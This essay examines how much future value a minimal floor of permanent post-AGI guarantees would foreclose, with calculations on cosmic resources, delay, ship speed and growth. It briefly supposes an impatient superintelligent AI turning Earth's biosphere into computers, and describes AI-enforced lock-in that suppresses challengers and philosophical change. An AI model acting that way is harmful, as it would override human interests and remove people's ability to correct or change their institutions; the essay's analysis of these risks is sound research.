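# How much future value would a minimal floor of permanent guarantees foreclose?

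## What is a minimal floor, and what does it mean for one to foreclose value?

A minimal floor is a short list of permanent guarantees meant to hold in every future, whatever else people decide. The idea is part of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Some people in that debate expect AGI to bring a hurried period in which a few treaties, constitutions or company charters settle who controls what for a very long time. Nobody knows enough to plan the far future well under such conditions. But agreeing on what to avoid looks easier than agreeing on what to aim for, so one proposal is to guarantee a few things permanently and leave everything else open.

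The obvious futures for a minimal floor to rule out are ones that hardly anyone would defend: rule by a cruel dictator who never dies, a world that forces people to go on living against their will, a single stagnant culture everywhere for good, and minds designed to hide their own suffering. Even these are harder to define than they look. To ban stagnation, for example, people would have to define it, and their definition would bind later people with very different lives and much better information.

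In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) warns against committing today to any particular vision of an ideal future, because we still have so much to learn about morality and the facts. A permanent floor closes off some futures by design, even though it seems to heed that warning. The value it forecloses is the value of the futures that would be possible without it but not with it.

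### Three sample guarantees

Many different lists would count as a minimal floor. Three guarantees cover most of the ground.

One minimal floor reserves enough resources for a very good life for everyone alive when AGI arrives. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives two reasons for something like it. First, building AI far more capable than people exposes everyone on Earth to some risk of catastrophe, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of the technology, so fairness calls for giving her a share of the gains. Second, generosity becomes cheap as the economy grows. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings, 5% of output would pay every person $40,000 a year.

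Another guarantee caps the power that any single actor may hold, whether a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. So while nobody yet knows who will end up with the most power, nearly everyone gains from agreeing to keep it spread out. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, which is weaker than a cap because a very powerful ruler could in principle allow it.

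The remaining guarantee bans one class of futures, such as those that contain minds built to suffer. This seems to foreclose the least value of the three, since few people want such minds, but the amount depends heavily on the wording. A ban on cruelty for its own sake removes very little, while a ban on creating any mind that might suffer could remove most digital minds and, on a strict reading, most children.

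### Why a rule might last

Promises of permanence have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, internal rebellion and new technologies that favour new values, and they argue that AGI could remove these causes. A stored digital mind can preserve what a rule means in far more detail than a written text, because people can ask it to judge new cases. Error correction keeps the copy exact over millions of years, and copies stored elsewhere protect it against accidents. AI systems that do not age could then enforce the rule. If experience changed their values, the institution running them could restart and consult an untouched copy of the original, or take a majority vote among many copies with different histories.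 An institution with uncontested economic and military power could also watch for anyone able to overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody, or almost nobody, can still change some value, rule or distribution of power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but mostly leave aside whether it is likely. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep following a rule over long periods, because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring contact with an alien civilisation.

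Enforcing a floor may foreclose more value than the rule itself. The institution in this account might have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, and settling parts of space beyond its control. A very cautious institution might halt progress in philosophy by suppressing any reasoning that could change its values, or might halt technological progress altogether. Enforcing the cap on power is especially awkward, because the enforcer would hold more power than anyone else.

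Finnveden and colleagues see some merit in a less rigid design, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few accepted ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A floor that could be changed in these ways would foreclose less value, but it would also guarantee less, since a vote could abolish it.

### How much there is to lose

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a civilisation starting from Earth could only ever reach a limited number of galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away are out of reach, even for something leaving Earth today at the speed of light. Less than 5% of observable galaxies are within that distance. This reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars; Moorhouse and MacAskill use 10²². Its resources are often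 called the cosmic endowment.

These are upper limits, and they assume that the standard model of cosmology is right. The volume within reach grows with the cube of travel speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

Other estimates are lower. Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, relying on Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). *How big is the cosmic endowment?* (Bostrom, 2014), an extract from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, bases its star counts on self-copying probes that travel at 50% and 99% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the probes launch once and then coast, losing speed as space expands, whereas Ord assumes that travellers maintain their speed. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe,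 compared with Ord's 400 billion. On their assumptions, the probes reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99%.

That explains a factor of about five between the highest of these counts and the 20 billion galaxies above. The star counts differ by a factor of a hundred, so the rest must come from the number of stars per galaxy, which works out to roughly 24 billion for the lower star count and 500 billion for the higher. This difference hardly matters for a guarantee stated as a share of all resources, but a fixed amount for each living person takes up a hundred times as large a share of 10²⁰ stars as of 10²².

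### A scale for the value of futures

How much value a given number of stars represents depends on one's moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has the value 0 and the best feasible future has the value 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how good a very well-informed observer would expect the future to be.

Gambles fix the points in between. A future has the value 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. In general, the value of a future *F* is the probability *p* at which

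*F* is as good as [best feasible future with probability *p*, extinction with probability 1 − *p*].

Futures worse than extinction fall below 0.

A future that scores 0.3 on this scale could be wonderful for everyone living in it and still fall far short of what was possible. The scale works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that obey the usual axioms of expected utility. Its inventors accept that some reasonable views do neither.

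To measure how much value a floor forecloses, we must set 1 as the value of the best feasible future *without* the floor. If we instead reset 1 to the best feasible future with the floor, a floor that made every future 10% worse would appear to foreclose nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill guard against the opposite case, in which resetting the scale makes an improvement to every future appear to achieve nothing.

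### Two measures of the loss

There are two ways to measure how much value a floor forecloses. The first is the fall in the best attainable value, which is how much worse the best future still open is than the best one open before. The second is the fall in expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. A floor can lower one without lowering the other.

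Suppose only two futures are possible. The great one has a value of 1 and a probability of 1%, and the modest one has a value of 0.2 and a probability of 99%. Now compare two floors. Floor A has a badly worded ban that makes the great future impossible, so the modest one becomes certain. Floor B has a cap on power that slows growth in the modest future and halves its value. The cap doesn't reduce the value of the great future, because people there would have spread power widely anyway.

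| | Best attainable value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 0.208 |
| Floor A (great future impossible) | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Floor B (modest future worth half as much) | 1 | 0.109 |

Floor A reduces the best attainable value by 80% but the expected value by about 4%, while Floor B reduces the expected value by almost half without changing the best attainable value.

Expected value is the better guide to a decision, but it depends on a guess about how well people will shape the future. If the great future had a probability of 50% instead of 1%, the expected value without a floor would be 0.6, and Floor A would destroy two thirds of it. A lowered ceiling is therefore much more worrying if you expect later generations to find and pursue the best futures than if you don't.

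MacAskill is closer to the second position. In an example that roughly reflects his views, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future is worth 0.1 if it does, so the expected value is 0.08. Because the starting value is so low, modest changes to ordinary futures matter a lot. A floor that reduced the value of survival from 0.1 to 0.075 would lower the expected value to 0.06, the same loss as doubling the risk of extinction from 20% to 40%.

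The two measures also differ in whether a floor can raise them. A floor removes options, so it can only lower the best attainable value or leave it unchanged. It can raise expected value, however, by ruling out a future worse than the ones that take its place. The future also does not necessarily stay open without a floor. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if every year brings some fixed chance of falling into a permanent state, society will probably end up in one over a long enough time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. Foreclosed value measures only what a floor loses, so it leaves out these possible benefits.

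### Where the losses come from

A floor can lower these numbers in four ways. First, it can set resources aside, because nobody else can use what the living hold by right. How much value is lost with those resources depends on the moral view, and if the living would have received their share anyway, the guarantee takes nothing from the future. Second, a floor can slow growth. A cap on power might do this if very large projects need a single owner or command, or if the enforcer won't let settlers travel beyond its reach.

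A minimal floor can also rule options out, and a short rule may foreclose as much value as a long one. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as almost every country today bans most recreational drugs. The inhabitants might never realize that they were missing these goods.

Finally, a floor can bind later generations who know more than the people who set it. A guarantee that looks harmless in every future people can now imagine could still forbid something that those generations have good reason to want. This loss is the hardest to estimate, because estimating it requires knowing what they will learn.

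## What share of reachable resources would give every living person a flourishing life?

Setting resources aside is the easiest to quantify of the ways a floor can lower the value of the future. About 8 billion people are alive, and the reachable universe contains roughly 10²² stars, so the share needed depends on how much each person gets. That amount is a choice, so it makes sense to start with a modest one and work up.

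Energy is a convenient unit, because anyone with enough of it can grow food, purify water, run computers and refine most materials. Ord puts humanity's present energy use at about 12 trillion watts, or 1,500 watts per person. Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, while the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, so Earth intercepts only 5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Even that sliver comes to 25 million watts per person. If people instead shared out the whole Sun, each would have 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 4,200 times what all of humanity uses now. (Some statistics also count the heat that power stations and engines waste. They put world energy use nearer 20 trillion watts, which lowers the multiple to about 2,500.)

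| What the floor reserves | What each person gets | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 25 million watts | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10¹⁶ watts | 10⁻²² |
| One star per person | 1 star | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The whole Milky Way | about 12 stars | 10⁻¹¹ |
| A million stars per person | 1 million stars | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A billion stars per person | 1 billion stars | 0.08% |
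| One galaxy per person | 1 galaxy | 40% |

The last row counts galaxies, while the others count stars. A floor of up to a billion stars per person would take less than a thousandth of the total. A floor of one galaxy per person would take 8 billion of about 20 billion galaxies, which is clearly too much to call minimal.

Giving every living person a galaxy may not be possible. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that 1 to 10 billion galaxies are reachable, not counting dwarf galaxies. At the top of that range, giving everyone one would use 80% of them, and at the bottom there would be one galaxy for every eight people. Ships would also have to average about 74% of the speed of light to reach 8 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, many of which are small. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe gives off about a billion times as much starlight as the Milky Way,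 so an equal division would give each person an eighth of the Milky Way's light.

Promising everyone one star is much safer, though the share it takes also depends on how far people travel. On the same figures, all reachable stars together give off as much light as about 10²⁰ Suns, so giving everyone a star as bright as the Sun would take 8 parts in 10¹¹. That is a hundred times the figure in the table but still negligible. If humanity never leaves the Milky Way, which has about 100 billion stars, one star each would take 8% of them.

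A flourishing life doesn't need a star, however. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimates that harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, a million watts could run 50,000 AI workers, each with the computing power of a brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, that much skilled labour would cost roughly $50 billion a year today. Earth could not safely support much more activity than this, because the planet has to radiate the waste heat into space. The remaining sunlight is needed to warm the planet and feed its plants. The first row of the table therefore means keeping Earth much as it is and giving everyone the equivalent of thousands of workers.

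### Wants that a finite amount can meet

These tiny shares matter only if people would be satisfied with what they provide. A want is resource-satiable if a finite amount of resources fully meets it. Hunger is one example, and most people would say the wish for a comfortable home is another. The term comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who apply it to values in general, including help for wild animals and the upkeep of beautiful or sentimental things. They argue that a very rich society should fulfil such a value when it has a little support and the only objection is the resources it would take. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

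They consider one case in which 5% of world output would give everyone an income of $40,000 a year, and another in which a single state is so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. If an excellent life also cost $40,000 a year, that state's economy would have to be about 3,700 times the size of the 2017 world economy. They suggest that in a really extreme case, it might hardly matter whether such a state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something.

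Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the economy grows, the cost of kinder farming falls relative to everything else, until even slight concern for animals is enough for the planner to choose it. A planner with no such concern would never switch. The priority in a very rich future is therefore to avoid zero generosity, and a permanent guarantee is one way to do that. Bostrom and colleagues mention two others: spreading influence among many actors with different values, or making sure that at least one extremely powerful actor is slightly generous.

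The gap between 5% of output and a few parts in 10³² mostly reflects when the share is measured. Once 5% of output can pay for the $40,000 income, ten more doublings of output would cut the share to 0.005%, and twenty would cut it to 5 parts in 100 million.

### What could make the share larger

Bostrom and colleagues claim only that many values have diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets". No one has observed human wants at anything near the scale of stars and galaxies, and some wants may not level off there.

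The wish to go on living is the most obvious candidate. In the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about AI from the AI Futures Project, the wealth people hold when AGI arrives turns into permanent claims on galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that extra galaxies keep mattering long after extra floor space in a mansion would stop, because the number of years a person can live rises almost in proportion to the usable energy that person controls. On this account, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

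These lives are very long. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. If people could store its light without loss, it would power a million-watt life for 4 × 10³⁰ years. Digital people might do better by waiting, because the universe is cooling and the least energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could run up to a trillion times as much computation as today, though he doubts that hardware could work reliably in such cold. Waiting would help everyone by the same factor, so someone with twice the energy would still get twice as much life.

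This is a good argument that the wish for more life has no ceiling, but it doesn't imply that a floor would require a large share of resources unless the floor has to satisfy that wish. Guaranteeing everyone a good life lasting 10³⁰ years would take less than one Sun per person. Only an equal division of the whole reachable universe could guarantee that nobody dies sooner than anyone else for lack of resources.

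The desire for rank causes a similar problem. *If the stars were given out today* divides 2 × 10²¹ stars in proportion to people's recent wealth. Adults worth less than $10,000 would get about 3 billion stars each, about 3% as many as the Milky Way contains. The 26 people worth more than $50 billion would get nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ each, about 150 million times as many. Its author finds it hard to imagine anyone's appetite going unsatisfied. That seems right for material appetites, but people also care about how they compare with others, and a bigger universe wouldn't change that. A floor that promised every living person at least half the average holding would reserve half of everything whether the universe contained 10²⁰ stars or 10²², and no floor could promise everyone more than the average.

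Some people want equality more for protection than for status. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that property is power, and that past a certain point the rich use what they have to take more from the poor, for example by paying for favourable laws. If so, a floor would be hard to keep even if it took only a small share of resources.

A third difficulty is that the share depends on the date. The sunlight falling on Earth is a negligible part of the Sun's output, but today it is nearly all the sunlight that anyone can collect. A commenter on *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* accepts that humanity's needs are small compared with what a superintelligent AI could eventually reach, but points out that they could still conflict with the AI's aims early on. If turning the biosphere into computers were the quickest way to get more computing power, an AI that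 was impatient and cared only slightly about humans might do it.

How long Earth stays this important depends on how fast industry in space can grow. One calculation in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* starts with a million-tonne colony that doubles every month. In about four years, it would grow by a factor of 10^14 and have enough capacity to take Mercury apart. The calculation ignores the need to get rid of heat, so the real time could be much longer. At that pace, though, setting aside half of the starting materials would delay growth by one doubling, or one month.

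Those few years may also settle who owns what. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. So people have more reason to fight over guarantees of nearby resources than of distant stars. Nearby stars are also scarce. *Contra AI 2040* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leaving the rest for later. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the density of stars near the Sun at about 0.14 per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). At that density, the first allocation would contain about 17 million stars, or one for every 470 people. The true number of stars is probably lower, because the Milky Way's disc thins out over that distance.

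Finally, some people want resources for moral projects that have no natural end. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that there will be far more resources than the welfare of living humans could use, and leaves open what to do with the rest. One option is to create new minds with good lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible can always use another star. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates, very roughly, that the energy of one star could support at least 10²⁵ human-equivalent lives at a time. By that estimate, giving each living person one star would use energy that could support at least 8 × 10³⁴ other lives at a time.

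That is a terrible loss in absolute terms, but only 8 parts in 10¹³ of the lives that all reachable stars could support. Unlimited moral aims give people a reason to want the floor as low as possible, but they don't increase the resources any particular floor requires, unless it has to provide for each person's own project as part of that person's flourishing. Such projects could be funded in other ways. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending an AI enforcer with every ship that leaves the solar system, and includes resources for impartial moral purposes among the public goods that a galactic tax could fund.

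### Fixed amounts, percentages and inherited claims

A guarantee that initially reserves one star for each living person could promise only that star, a percentage of all reachable resources, or one star for each living person and each of their descendants. All three could start out at the same size, but they would later require very different amounts of resources.

A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as people reach more resources, and most of the tiny numbers above depend on this. The risk is that people reach less than the drafters expected. A shortfall would hardly matter if each person were promised one star, but it could make a promise of one galaxy each impossible to keep. Fixed promises are harder to meet when income is lower than expected, as Illinois has found with the public pensions that its constitution protects.

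A floor set as a fixed percentage reserves a known share of resources, but the amount each person gets depends on how much is reachable. If the floor reserves 1% for people now alive, each of them gets 12.5 billion stars if 10²² are reachable, or 125 million if 10²⁰ are. Nobody has to know the size of the reachable universe to write this rule, and a mistaken estimate can't make it take more than 1%. But the share stays at 1% however many stars there are, and at 10²² the rule reserves 12.5 billion times as many as a guarantee of one star each. Recipients might hardly notice the difference between 0.1% and 10%, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, but everyone with a use for the remaining resources would.

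Alaska shares common wealth with its residents through its Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and has paid a dividend since 1982. The dividend was $2,072 per person in 2015. Residents split the total equally, so when more people move to Alaska, each payment gets smaller and the total stays the same. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) proposes something similar for space, run by an international body modelled on the International Seabed Authority.

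The drafters would also have to decide whether people may sell their share. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* finds that plans for sharing wealth after AGI differ mainly in who controls the capital. Some give people cash, some give them assets they may not freely sell, and others leave everything in a government fund. *Contra AI 2040* favours a total ban on selling, mortgaging or leasing out one's share of space. It cites the former Soviet Union, where ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade.

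If each person gets one star, a ban on sales would leave at most 8 parts in 10¹³ of the stars idle. If each person gets a galaxy, the ban could keep 40% of the reachable universe from people with better uses for it. Both figures assume that the claims will be honoured. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that today's property rights will carry over into ownership of galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination.

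An entitlement that passes in full to every descendant is by far the most dangerous of the three. Suppose that each of 8 billion people receives one star, that every new child or digital copy also receives one, and that nobody dies. The number of stars people may claim then doubles each time the population doubles.

| Doublings | People with a claim | Share of 10²² stars | Time at 1% growth a year | Time if copies double monthly |
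|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | now | now |
| 10 | 8.2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 700 years | 10 months |
| 20 | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,400 years | 20 months |
| 30 | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.09% | 2,100 years | 2½ years |
| 40 | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 88% | 2,800 years | 3 years 4 months |
| 41 | 1.8 × 10²² | 176% | 2,900 years | 3 years 5 months |

The claims look harmless for the first thirty doublings, but after eleven more they exceed all reachable resources. A smaller entitlement delays this surprisingly little. If each person and each descendant received only 25 million watts, an equal share of the sunlight that now falls on Earth, the claims would absorb all reachable stars after about 104 doublings, or less than nine years at one doubling a month.

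People could not actually take possession of stars this fast. The volume of a settled region grows with the cube of its radius, so a population that grows by 1% a year at constant density must extend its radius by a third of 1% a year. At a radius of 300 light-years, that is one light-year per year, the speed of light. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* finds a similar limit of 70 to 100 parsecs (about 230 to 330 light-years) at growth rates between 0.87% and 1.23%. A population that doubled every month would hit the limit about a third of a light-year from home, before reaching even the nearest star. Its legal claims could keep doubling, and would prevent others from using stars that the heirs could not reach.

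Bostrom and colleagues observe that rich countries let people have as many children as they like and support children whose parents can't provide for them. This policy works because human families grow slowly, and it would quickly fail if parents were digital minds that could copy themselves at will. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040* raises the same problem, and the piece's author replies that the law could treat all copies of a person as one owner.

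That reply resembles a rule that Bostrom and colleagues describe for voting, in which people who create a copy or a child split their vote with it, keeping the family's total fixed. If the same rule applied to resources, guaranteeing one star each would permanently take 8 parts in 10¹³ of reachable resources. A family of a million sharing a star like the Sun would still be very rich, since each member would have 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. But if a family kept growing by 1% a year, each member's share would fall to a million watts after about 4,800 years and keep shrinking. The family would still have its star, but the floor would no longer guarantee each member a good life.

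Bostrom and colleagues describe another approach, in which anyone creating a new mind must first set aside enough to give it a good life. Society could also allow some new minds without this payment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Every descendant would then have enough, and the original guarantee would never have to expand. But people would have to accept a lasting limit on their freedom to have children or copy themselves.

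## How much of the future is lost to delay, slower expansion or a ceiling on growth?

A floor can reduce future value even if it reserves no stars, because its rules might make people leave the solar system later, travel more slowly or stop growing too soon. Even a very long delay reduces the value of the whole future only slightly. Slower travel reduces it much more, and a permanent ceiling on growth can eliminate almost all of it.

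### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars in total. With technology that engineers have already outlined on paper, the resources around one star could support about 10⁴² computing operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second of delay.

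For people who doubt that computers could host minds, Bostrom offers a lower figure based on 10 billion biological humans around each star. Even then, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last billions of years, whereas the delays people today could cause or prevent last years or decades. If the usable future were a billion years long, 1% of it would be 10 million years. Bostrom therefore reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

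This argument depends on a moral view that adds up good lives and doesn't count later ones for less. Bostrom thinks it also holds if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. Whether value is lost in proportion to resources is a separate question.

A floor that makes extinction even slightly less likely is worth a thousand-year delay in settlement. But a badly worded permanent rule could itself destroy most of humanity's potential, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A 1% chance of that is as bad as a delay of tens of millions of years.

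### A year's delay as a share of the total

Because space is expanding, light that leaves Earth next year will fall about one light-year short of the 16.5 billion light-years that light leaving now can reach, measured by today's distances between galaxies. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a small cut in the radius reduces the volume by three times as large a proportion. The loss from a year's delay is therefore

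3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. For delays of up to a million years, the table below multiplies the yearly loss by the number of years. For longer delays it uses Ord's figures, because the yearly loss changes as space expands.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
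|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5.5 million |
| 1 million years | 0.018% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

The percentages are nearly the same for slower ships, as long as they travel above 2% of the speed of light. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sees no case here for a "grand strategy of haste". Waiting a year would be worth it if it raised the chance of success, or improved what people did in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. By the same arithmetic, it would also be worth it if it made ships faster by one part in 16.5 billion.

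Bostrom's lost lives come from a different kind of waste, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one part in 10 billion of its light. Together with the lost galaxies, that makes about one part in 3.5 billion a year. The wasted light may matter even less, because Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. If people learned to use black holes this way, all the light a star ever gave off would be less than a fiftieth of the energy they could get from the star's matter.

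Bostrom's estimate of how much delay is worth accepting to reduce existential risk is cautious by Ord's figures, which imply that the reachable volume would take about 50 million years to shrink by 1%. A floor that delayed settlement by a century would make up for the loss if it lowered existential risk by one part in 55 million. In the earlier example, setting aside half the starting materials of a fast-growing space industry caused a delay of one month, which a risk reduction of one part in 66 billion would offset.

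All of this depends on how dark energy behaves, since it drives the expansion. Ord mentions two alternatives to the standard model. In one, dark energy would strengthen until the expansion of space tore everything apart, down to atoms, which would leave people less time. In the other, its effect would be weak enough that travellers could reach any number of galaxies, so delay would matter less.

### Slower ships

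Travelling more slowly loses far more than leaving late. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed if ships maintain that speed, so going 10% slower loses 27% of it (1 − 0.9³). A delay would have to last about 1.7 billion years to lose as much. Even a 1% cut in speed loses about 3%, the same as waiting 160 million years.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation might launch ships to every reachable galaxy. Machines would first take Mercury apart over about 31 years and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Electromagnetic guns or similar launchers would then fire probes directly at each galaxy. Each probe would carry a rocket for slowing down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials. Faster probes need more fuel to stop, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume launch speeds of 50% of the speed of light for fission rockets,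 80% for fusion and 99% for antimatter. In the fusion case, the whole launch would use about as much energy as the Sun produces in six hours, which gives the paper its title, *Eternity in six hours*.

| Launch speed | Distance reached | Galaxies reached | Galaxies expected from the cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 2.2 billion |
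| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 530 million |

The last column scales the count at 99% of light speed by the cube of speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts fall much faster as launch speed drops, because their probes coast and the expansion of space slows them. When the distances between galaxies have doubled, a coasting probe has half its original momentum. Near the speed of light, an object can lose a lot of momentum without losing much speed, so a probe that left at 99% of light speed is still moving at 96%, while one that left at 50% has slowed to 28%. By Armstrong and Sandberg's equations, launching at 89% of light speed instead of 99% would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about two thirds.

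Ships could avoid most of this loss by making many shorter trips and accelerating again for each one. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so Ord expects the time spent at each stop to make little difference to the average speed. A rule that delayed ships at every stop would therefore probably lower their average speed only slightly. If stops were 3 million light-years apart and each lasted an extra 1,000 years, ships travelling near the speed of light would be about 0.03% slower on average and reach about 0.1% fewer galaxies.

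A floor might make ships heavier, for example if each had to carry an AI enforcer, as Forethought proposes. The enforcer might not weigh much, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data for a probe's AI and its blueprints would take up little more than a few grams. They also calculate that if the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, launching at 80% of light speed would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Waiting that long would lose only one part in 480,000 of the reachable galaxies. Launching at 50% of light speed would use 938 years of the Sun's output but reach 85% fewer galaxies. If a floor adds weight, it would therefore be better to leave later than to fly slower.

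*Eternity in six hours* leads to similar advice about preparation in general. *To reduce astronomical waste* recommends spending as long as necessary on research and then travelling very fast. A commenter objects that settling the nearest galaxies early would provide far more resources for that research. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, supports doing both, by expanding slowly nearby to gather resources and then using them to travel far at high speed. So a floor that discouraged early settlement nearby could do more harm than the delay alone, if it left people with less energy for the fast ships.

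### Slower growth

People who worry about small restrictions often appeal to compound growth. Suppose a floor lowers the growth of energy use from 10% a year to 9%. The Sun gives off 3.3 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses. Energy use growing by 10% a year would reach the Sun's full output in 327 years, by which time growth of 9% a year would have reached only about 5% of that output.

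That looks like a disaster, but the slower economy reaches the same level a little under 35 years later. After that there is no gap, because neither economy can take more from the Sun than the Sun gives off. In general, if energy use has to grow by a factor *R*, the delay is

ln *R* × [1 ÷ ln(1 + slower rate) − 1 ÷ ln(1 + faster rate)].

| Growth rate instead of 10% | Delay in using the Sun's full output | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
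|---|---|---|
| 9% | 35 years | 1 part in 160 million |
| 5% | 310 years | 1 part in 18 million |
| 1% | 2,800 years | 1 part in 2 million |
| 0.1% | 31,000 years | 1 part in 180,000 |
| 0.01% | 310,000 years | 1 part in 18,000 |

An economy growing at 0.01% a year takes almost 7,000 years to double, but even growth that slow would lose only a tiny share of the galaxies. Growth would have to be zero or extremely close to it to lose a large share.

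With advanced AI, the delays could be much shorter. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes about 45 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take less than four years, and a floor that made each doubling take 10% longer would add about four and a half months. Once people have spread a few hundred light-years from home, the speed of travel limits them more than the rate of growth does.

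This argument assumes that growth ends at a limit the floor doesn't change. Energy has such a limit, and so does the number of calculations a given amount of energy can support. It is less clear whether there is a limit to knowledge, or to people's skill at turning energy into good lives. If the value people got from each watt kept rising forever, a floor that slowed that rise would leave a gap that never closed.

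Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, makes this difference precise. Suppose *v* is the value humanity produces each year, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve of *v* over time. A one-off delay shifts the whole curve later. If humanity's end date doesn't move, the cost is roughly

(*v* at the end − *v* now) × length of the delay.

Under this formula, the loss from a delay is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, provided that *v* ends up at the same level. The loss from a permanent reduction in *v*, however, is the size of that reduction multiplied by the entire duration of the future.

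Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will eventually produce 100. A 35-year delay loses 99 × 35, or about 3,500 units. A ceiling that holds the final level at 99 loses only 1 unit a year, but its total loss passes that of the delay after about 3,500 years and reaches a billion units after a billion years.

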